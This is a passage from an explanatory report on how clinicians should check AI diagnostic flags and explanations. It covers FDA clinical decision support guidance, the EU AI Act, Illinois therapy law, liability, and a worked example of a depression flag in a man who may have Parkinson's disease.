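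Cochran and colleagues (2021) compared the narcotics score with pharmacy patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, and considered the score useful for initial screening. Their study is evidence that the score is associated with what patients report about themselves, but it does not show that patients fare better when a doctor sees the score.

The company says the scores support clinical judgement and should not be the sole justification for providing or refusing medication. But a doctor who fears an investigation for overprescribing may find it safer to refuse. The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021 that a gynaecologist had ended the care of a woman with severe endometriosis after a NarxCare report. The woman later learned that drugs prescribed for her dogs were recorded under her name, a kind of error she could have explained quickly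 if someone had asked her. One case cannot show how often this happens, and a doctor might have reacted the same way to the prescription list without any score.

### Explanations in deterioration alerts

Hospital staff can check an alert about a patient's physical state more quickly, because the patient is usually a few steps away. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's warning system. Each alert came with two lists of three contributing factors, each list produced by a different explanation method.

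The lists disagreed. For one patient, the main factor in the first list was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second list omitted it. This worried the clinicians less than one might expect. They said they would treat any explanation as a prompt to examine the patient, and several trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. They wanted to see trends in breathing and blood pressure, and had little use for factors such as length of stay, which they already knew and could not act on.

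Used this way, an explanation does not have to be faithful to the model, as Fok and Weld argued, but a wrong one could still waste time if it leads a nurse to check the wrong thing first. The method also does not help when the model fails to raise an alert, because the nurse then has no explanation to prompt a visit.

Every prediction in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations may not extend to false alarms. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians gain experience with it. This is plausible, but it rests on the clinicians' forecasts, because none of them had used an AI-driven alert at work. A clinician who stops reading explanations after a good first year would also struggle to notice if the model later got worse.

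Clinicians in the Netherlands also wanted information they could act on. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output in their ordinary work. Some clinicians learned by experimenting with the system, much as the Allegheny screeners did. The clinicians largely relied on their institutions to decide whether a tool was trustworthy and who was accountable for it, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors they found.

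## What the law requires of the reviewing professional

The Dutch clinicians Mingels studied left questions of accountability largely to their institutions. Legislators have begun to answer some of these questions, mostly by regulating the companies that make AI tools and the organisations that use them. A US federal law exempts some software from medical device rules if a professional can review the basis of its advice. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many systems and already bans some emotion recognition. Illinois has gone further by placing duties directly on therapists.

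### Independent review in US law

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, restates the four conditions for this exemption. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
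2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

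The FDA counts psychologists and clinical social workers as health care professionals, along with doctors and nurses. Software that advises patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption.

The first condition rules out every tool that analyses X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides, however well its output is explained. It probably also rules out the software that flagged the 67-year-old man, which analyses his voice and face. FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a person coughing or reciting sentences. Such tools can still reach the market under FDA's oversight, as Canvas Dx did.

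To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the purpose of the software and the professionals and patients it is for
- the medical information it uses, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including whom the data represent and how well it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

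The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and a developer can meet the condition in another way. However, the FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice on an urgent decision, because there is too little time. The agency also notes that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, made a minor correction on 29 January, and still listed the guidance as final in September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the 2022 version had dropped a proposal not to enforce the device rules against some software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the US Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that were arguably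 not in the statute.

The 2026 version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still considers such software a device, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it would not act against a tool that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate the same tool if it predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA did not invite public comment first, which is unusual when changes are more than minor.

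### Two ranked lists of drugs

Two of FDA's examples, a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs and one that ranks depression treatments, show how important disclosure is. Both tools use the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and rank only treatments that FDA has authorised.

The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label. The depression tool is a regulated device because it does not provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings. A developer who added this information could presumably claim the exemption without changing the ranking.

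This kind of disclosure is more useful than a list of influential features, because the doctor can compare the evidence with the patient. The man's doctor could find out, for example, if the studies behind the first-ranked antidepressant had excluded people with Parkinson's disease. But the legal test concerns what the software enables a professional to do, so an exempt tool does not become a device if the doctor never opens a study. In the *JAMA* experiment, clinicians' accuracy hardly recovered even though the screen showed evidence of the model's fault.

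Attributions, which show the variables that most influenced a recommendation, can also count towards the exemption. The FDA classes one tool for planning follow-up after a mammogram as a device partly because it does not show these variables. The guidance sets no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model, so a misleading list of variables could look like adequate disclosure.

### Human oversight in the EU

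The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emotion recognition. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment, or safety components of those products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers (usually the developers) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

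Neither article requires a clinician to check a particular result in a particular way. The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, while the clinician receives information and the power to reject the result. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also calls the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a manual contains a warning, but can hardly establish what a doctor was aware of while using the system.

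Awareness may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' second experiment had confirmed they knew what a hidden score meant, but still missed more treatments. The call screeners in Allegheny County had the authority to override their tool, but some felt pressure not to override it. The "support" that Article 26 requires could include protection from such pressure, if regulators interpret it broadly.

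Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a July 2026 amendment, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
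| Oversight of high-risk products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and its maker can sell more copies without losing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For medical devices, the European Commission can also limit some of the duties, including those in Article 14, where other EU law gives equal protection.

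The amendment weakened the rule on training too. Providers and deployers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls this a seemingly less strict obligation. Article 26 still requires competence and training for the oversight of high-risk systems.

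### An explanation for the person assessed

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

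This right would not cover many diagnostic tools, because it excludes medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. It also does not clearly require an attribution. A clinic might satisfy it by telling the man that software had flagged him, that a doctor had then examined him, and which findings led to the diagnosis. He would learn more from that account than from a table of Shapley values, but he might still not learn that the software had listed "slow speech".

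The starting date is also less clear than it appears in the table. Article 86 takes effect in August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until then, because none are yet classified as high-risk.

### Emotion recognition at work and in school

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. A school therefore cannot use software to detect bored pupils, and a hospital cannot use it to monitor whether nurses are cheerful. A psychiatrist who uses similar software to assess a patient falls outside the ban.

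The Act's preamble lists the reasons for concern as "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", as quoted in Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). Barrett and colleagues raised the same scientific problems in 2019, and these also apply to medical uses, since a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a clinic than in an office. The possible benefit to patients and the safeguards that apply to medical products can justify the medical exception, but greater accuracy cannot.

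According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the Act's transparency requirements now cover permitted emotion recognition systems. Deployers must tell people when such a system is being used on them.

### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It applies to therapy and psychotherapy, including diagnosis, and regulates the licensed professional directly. Its definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, clinical social workers and counsellors, but not physicians.

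These professionals may use AI for administrative work and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent. AI may analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, subject to the professional's review. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces.

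The law also bars professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate treatment recommendations or plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. It may not detect emotions or mental states, even if a professional reviews the output. Each violation can bring a fine of up to 10,000 dollars.

An Illinois psychologist therefore could not use the depression software on the man, even after examining him thoroughly, but the rule would not apply to an Illinois physician. The EU, by contrast, bans emotion recognition in offices and schools but allows it for medical reasons.

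The law does not define what it means to "detect" a mental state. A program that adds up a client's answers to a depression questionnaire does little more than a therapist could do by hand, but one that infers despair from pauses relies on a much less certain link between the two. Under a strict reading, the law could forbid either program if it counts as AI. It could also prevent therapists from using a system that flags signs of suicidal thinking in a transcript, which may be the rule's most serious drawback.

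### What each law expects of a reviewer

The US exemption depends on a professional who has the time, training and information to reach an independent judgement. This is reasonable to expect with a list of treatments that has the studies attached. It would be much less reasonable with a heatmap or a voice score, which the exemption's first condition excludes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more, because overseers must notice malfunctions as well as judge individual results. A clinician seldom sees enough cases to do both. The requirement would be more realistic if deployers assigned review of the model to a statistician with access to error rates, and review of individual cases to the clinician. Article 14 allows this division but does not require it.

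Illinois accepts professional review as a safeguard for AI-written treatment plans but not for AI judgements about a client's emotions. The experiments give some support to that distinction. Psychiatrists can recognise bad treatment advice when asked to rate it, whereas no one can look up what a client truly felt. But wrong recommendations swayed clinicians who were choosing drugs, so a therapist's signature on an AI-written treatment plan is weak evidence that the therapist would have noticed a mistake in it.

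### Who is liable for a wrong decision

None of these rules determines who pays when a patient is harmed. To win a negligence claim, a patient must usually show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury and a loss (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024, *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*). When the defendant is a doctor, the dispute is usually about the breach, which depends on what a reasonably competent colleague would have done.

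Suppose the man's doctor follows the software, treats him for depression and misses his Parkinson's disease. The man's lawyer would argue that a competent doctor would have examined his arms. The doctor might reply that it was reasonable to rely on an authorised tool. If the man is in fact depressed and the doctor overrides a correct flag, the man's lawyer would certainly cite the clinic's record of the software's warning.

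Legal scholars disagree about whether following or rejecting AI advice is riskier for doctors. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that US law generally protects doctors who provide standard care, even if an AI system correctly recommended something else. Doctors would then have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the views of about 2,000 US adults as potential jurors. Accepting AI advice to give standard care lowered a doctor's risk of being held liable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than the 2019 analysis implied, although people may judge differently in a real trial than in a questionnaire.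 The standard of care could also change, since ignoring a tool that most colleagues use may eventually count as careless.

A second dispute is about how much of the blame belongs to the developer. One argument for holding the professional responsible is that the professional makes the final decision and can examine the patient. The argument against is that professionals often cannot detect a faulty model, even with an explanation. The US exemption may make this worse for doctors, because a developer that qualifies for it has said that professionals should not rely primarily on its recommendations, and could repeat that statement in court.

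In 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives to make claims over AI easier. The AI Liability Directive would have created a presumption of causality that defendants could rebut. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision, so it would not have resolved the dispute over clinicians. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It can help a patient claim against a manufacturer without proving negligence, but the clinician's negligence is still judged under national law.

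A fair division of blame would depend on what each party could have found out. If the software responded to background noise in the clinic, the man's doctor had little chance of knowing, and the developer should have tested for it. If nobody examined a man with a still face for Parkinson's disease, the doctor should answer for that, even if the software recommended treatment for depression. A hospital that kept using the tool after receiving several reports of the same mistake would share the blame.

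## How to check a candidate cause before acting on it

The man's doctor still has to decide what to do about the flag, whoever would be liable for a mistake. The software listed slow speech and little facial movement as its reasons, and Parkinson's disease could explain both. The table lists eight steps for checking such reasons, drawn from published guidance and from the studies of how checking fails, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

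| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement before seeing the output | Randomised experiments, with mixed results |
| Confirm that the explanation is faithful | Computer tests, which many explanations failed |
| Ask how the developers made the label | Documented cases of misleading labels |
| List rival explanations, including social and technical ones | Expert audits and clinical reviews |
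| Seek evidence that the model did not use | Clinical guidelines, probability theory and field data |
| Ask the person concerned | Clinical guidelines and a little experimental evidence |
| Choose an action that is safe if the cause is wrong | Reasoning alone |
| Record the verdict and follow the outcome | Reasoning, and experiments in which doctors failed to learn from outcomes |

### What the flag is worth

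Suppose that 10% of the clinic's patients are depressed. The software flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of the others (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 who are depressed and 180 of the 900 who are not. The chance that a flagged patient is depressed is therefore

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{80}{260}\approx31\%$$

The man's score of 0.70 does not contradict this. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, point out that a score of 0.82 can be read as a probability of 82% only if predicted risks have matched observed frequencies in a defined group of patients.

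The flag may be even less informative for people with Parkinson's disease, because the disease produces the signs that the software counts. Suppose 30% of them are depressed, and the software flags 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 270 with depression and 490 without, so 36% of those flagged would be depressed, only slightly more than the 30% in the whole group. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

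### The doctor's own judgement

Before opening the report, the doctor writes down a provisional diagnosis and the reasons for it. If the doctor noted a tremor or a stiff arm, a flag for depression in the report is no reason to disregard it.

The best support for recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026) gave 160 trainee teachers AI advice on classroom scenarios (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). When the advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own answer first had about 1.9 times the odds of matching the experts' answer. When the advice was sound, the order made no significant difference. One misleading recommendation attributed a pupil's silence to a lack of engagement, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

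Results from doctors are less favourable to judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors saw a language model's analysis either before or after giving their own. Overall scores were similar, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right in that trial, so the result has little bearing on faulty advice. Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Xu and colleagues' skin experiments found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders.

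The step is therefore most useful where wrong advice is common or has serious consequences. It may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), patients' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor made a judgement first.

The doctor should keep the note out of the software until the software has produced its own analysis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor entered answers first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

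### The explanation and the label

A doctor cannot test an explanation's faithfulness during an appointment, but can look up whether anyone has tested it. If a test shows that changing the speech rate in recordings barely changes the score, "slow speech" is not why the software flagged the man, and the doctor should treat the flag as unexplained.

Language models need the same scrutiny. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of the symptoms that clinical models cited had driven their answers. It recommends treating explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning, and warns that an explanation is not faithful just because the model repeats it. Asking the model to check itself is no substitute. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which ten language models, when asked "Are you sure?", changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

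Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, instead want explanations to show practitioners why a recommendation makes sense. Where appropriate, they would favour plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Such explanations could help a nurse carry out a sound recommendation, but they would make any error in a doubtful one harder to see. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep these explanations faithful.

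The doctor also needs to know what the tool learned to predict. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers supply a datasheet describing whose data they used and how they collected and labelled it. If the labels were observers' ratings of how depressed people looked, the doctor should set the man's flag aside, because a tool trained on such ratings would repeat the observers' prejudice. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports that the more the disease masks a person's face, the more clinicians and peers perceive that person as depressed, whatever the person feels.

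Questionnaire scores are a better label, but they can also mislead. *Behind the Mask* lists fatigue, insomnia and poor concentration among the symptoms that depression shares with Parkinson's disease.

### Rival explanations

The doctor then lists what else could have produced the flag, along with a finding that would support each possibility.

| Rival explanation | Finding that would support it |
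|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Stiff arms, a tremor at rest, or finger taps that get smaller and slower |
| Side effect of a drug | The change began after he started a drug that blocks dopamine, such as an antipsychotic |
| Cognitive impairment | He pauses to search for words and does poorly on a memory test |
| Lifelong manner | His family say he has always talked like this |
| Unease with the interview or its language | He speaks faster at home or in his first language |
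| Fault in the recording | The sound lags, or a second recording gives a much lower score |

The report can use one term, such as "slow speech", for two different problems. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, a review, explains that slower production of sounds may reflect a problem with movement, while more pauses may reflect a problem with thinking. The review also found that several studies had not properly controlled for participants' cognitive status, so their models may have learned to treat signs of cognitive impairment as signs of depression.

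The group that lists rival causes should include people with different expertise, as the panel that discussed eye photographs and X-rays did. There is strong evidence that rival causes exist, but the idea that writing them down reduces a doctor's errors rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

### Evidence the model did not use

If an interview about mood is positive for 90% of depressed people and 15% of others, regardless of what the software found, it would be positive for 72 of the 80 flagged patients who are depressed and 27 of the 180 who are not. A positive interview would therefore raise a flagged patient's chance of depression from 31% (80 of 260) to 73% (72 of 99), and a negative one would lower it to 5% (8 of 161).

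Looking at the man's face again would not have this effect, because the 180 false alarms are mostly people who move or speak slowly, and most of them would look depressed to the doctor too. A second observation helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first. The Allegheny call screeners, for example, could use the caller's account, which the model did not have.

A physical examination can be hard to interpret because depression can look like Parkinson's disease. *Reduced striatal dopamine transmission as a transdiagnostic substrate of psychomotor retardation* (Leong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 25% and 50% of people with depression are visibly slowed. They can have the slow walk, hunched posture, blank face and quiet speech of Parkinson's disease, though usually to a lesser degree. One difference is that repeated movements tend to get progressively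 smaller or slower in Parkinson's disease, which is not clearly the case in psychiatric conditions.

*Individual parkinsonian motor signs and striatal dopamine transporter deficiency* found that the degree of slowness did not separate patients with normal dopamine scans from those with abnormal ones. It also cites a video study in which even specialists found progressive slowness very hard to identify. A family doctor's finger-tapping test can therefore justify a referral but cannot rule out Parkinson's disease. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises doctors to suspect Parkinson's in people with tremor, stiffness, slowness, or problems with balance or gait. It advises referring them quickly, before treating them for Parkinson's, to a specialist who can distinguish it from similar conditions.

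### Asking the man

NICE's *Depression in adults* suggests asking whether, in the last month, the person has often been bothered by feeling down, depressed or hopeless, and whether they have often been bothered by having little interest or pleasure in doing things. A "yes" to either question should lead to a fuller assessment that covers severity, duration, history and effects on daily life, rather than only counting symptoms.

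A person's facial expression may not match what they report feeling. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment in which people with Parkinson's disease showed less facial expression than others while watching amusing videos but reported similar amusement.

Self-report has limits too. Some people deny low mood, and Leong and colleagues note that loss of pleasure is associated with slowness in Parkinson's disease as well as in depression. A "yes" to only the second question is therefore consistent with either illness. If he answers "no" to both and his family agree, the doctor has little reason to treat him for depression, whatever his score.

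The doctor should also tell the patient that software flagged him and name the two signs. The patient may reply that his speech and handwriting both changed a year ago, which would make Parkinson's disease more likely.

### An action that is safe if the cause is wrong

Suppose the man says he has lost interest in things, and his arms seem a little stiff. The doctor could refer him to a movement specialist, arrange a full assessment of his mood and book a review. If he has only Parkinson's disease, he avoids an unnecessary antidepressant. If he has only depression, he attends one specialist appointment he didn't need, but his care for depression doesn't have to wait for it. If he has both, the doctors find both.

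Prescribing an antidepressant and closing the case would be right only if depression were the whole explanation. Adding an antipsychotic later could do more harm, since NICE warns that several antipsychotics can worsen the movement problems of Parkinson's disease.

It is sometimes safer to act before the cause is known. NICE advises clinicians always to ask people with depression directly about suicidal thoughts, and to urgently refer anyone at considerable immediate risk to specialist mental health services. This advice applies whether or not anyone knows why the man speaks slowly.

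If the patient and his doctor decide to treat depression, NICE recommends the least intrusive treatment that suits his needs, with a review after two to four weeks. If his mood lifts but his movements stay slow, the doctor should look again for Parkinson's disease.

### The verdict and the outcome

The record should contain the doctor's first judgement, the software's version and output, the evidence on each side, the action and the reason for it. Di Palma and colleagues add that a named person should deal with any remaining uncertainty, and that a date or symptom should trigger a review. For example, "possible Parkinson's disease" might become "neurology appointment in March, sooner if he falls".

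Even a confirmed diagnosis of depression does not establish what is slowing the man down, and follow-up may have to last for years. Leong and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which people with depression had about twice the usual risk of later developing Parkinson's disease, with reported intervals of 2 to 16 years between the diagnoses.

To learn about the tool, a clinic has to link what the tool displayed to what the doctor did and what happened next, including cases where the doctor overrode the tool. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) proposes collecting data this way. The clinic also needs to assess some patients the tool did not flag, because outcomes among flagged patients alone can make a useless label look accurate. In the example of 1,000 patients, the tool did not flag 20 people with depression.

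### Disagreement and similar cases

Di Palma and colleagues treat disagreement between a clinician and the software as a diagnostic signal. They advise checking the inputs, the evidence, the tool's intended use and whether any features are missing, then trying another method or getting a second opinion if the stakes are high enough. One author did all the coding for their framework, which still needs testing with patients.

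For this man, a neurologist would be a more useful second reviewer than another psychiatrist, who might share the first one's blind spots. The second reviewer should examine him before reading either the flag or the first opinion. If the reviewers still disagree, a vote or an average would hide the disagreement. They should record both views, name the finding that would decide between them, and meanwhile choose an action that is acceptable under either view. This advice is based on reasoning.

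The software's record on similar patients can provide another check on a candidate cause. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Participants did not make better decisions when told the AI's overall accuracy, but they did when told how it had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

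The doctor might learn that 14 of 40 flagged patients with suspected Parkinson's disease turned out to be depressed. That is 35%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The clinic has to choose these patients by suspected illness, because choosing them by speech and facial movement would repeat the software's error in the comparison.

### When to stop

Some checks cannot be completed, and the candidate cause should then play no part in the decision. The patient still needs care. These rules also rest mainly on reasoning:

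- **No independent evidence.** If the doctor has only the video and cannot examine or interview the man, the record should say "unconfirmed" and the next action should be an appointment in person.
- **No time.** In an emergency, the doctor should treat the urgent problem by the usual standards and leave the explanation for later.
- **No reviewer with the needed knowledge.** The doctor should refer the man. NICE gives the same advice to practitioners who are not competent to carry out a mental health assessment.

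A recurring mistake has to be reported to the hospital and the developer. Liu and colleagues describe "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the tool falls below one, the hospital withdraws it immediately, without debating whether the latest figures are bad enough.

Any check has to allow for chance variation. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow statistical limits from manufacturing. If 31% of flagged patients usually turn out to be depressed, a clinic that assesses 100 of them should expect about 31 cases. Chance alone would rarely bring the number below 17, three standard deviations under the expected figure, so a result of 12 should be investigated.

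### Finding the time

Few clinics could fully review every flag. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each written case, even without a patient to examine. With 260 flags per 1,000 patients, people would soon follow a lengthy procedure without thinking.

Most of the checks concern the tool rather than the individual patient. Before anyone uses it, the hospital and developer can test its explanations for faithfulness, investigate the labels and look for rival explanations. They can repeat these checks when the software changes. In *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) also propose testing explanations for faithfulness before deployment.

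Checkers can follow the steps of Liu and colleagues' audit, in which auditors define what the tool is for and what harm it could do, map where errors might arise, collect the documents and data, test the tool, and decide what has to change. They count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from flawed reasoning, because such reasoning signals a high risk of future mistakes. For example, they would count it as an error if the software correctly flagged a patient as depressed but did so because of noise in the room.

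One such audit examined a tool for detecting hip fractures. The tool's overall error rate was 2.5%, but reviewers noticed that many of the errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. The equivalent here would be to run the depression tool on people who have Parkinson's disease but not depression, and count how many it flags.

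If there were many, the hospital could stop using the tool, exclude people with Parkinson's disease, or require an examination before anyone acts on a flag. Exclusion would not have protected this man, who has not yet been diagnosed with the disease. Liu and colleagues add that excluding a group can leave it with worse care.

Reporting standards can help a hospital before it buys an AI tool. Liu and colleagues note that SPIRIT-AI, which covers clinical trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI, which covers trial reports, both require an analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation, including how people use the system. Following these standards does not guarantee that a trial included people with Parkinson's disease. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline, recommends testing a tool again on the local population and recalibrating it if its performance drops.

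After that work, the doctor's part is a short note, two questions, a brief examination and a decision about referral. Most of this is ordinary care for a man of 67 who has slowed down.

It is less clear who should do the rest. Liu and colleagues observed in 2022 that medical training does not teach the necessary clinical and computing skills together. The review *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (2026) found that there is still no harmonised guidance on who must be in an audit team and no formal requirement for how often to audit. A small clinic without a statistician would have to rely on an audit by the developer or a larger hospital. If neither can show how the tool performs on people with Parkinson's disease, the clinic would do better to ask its older patients the two questions and not use the software.
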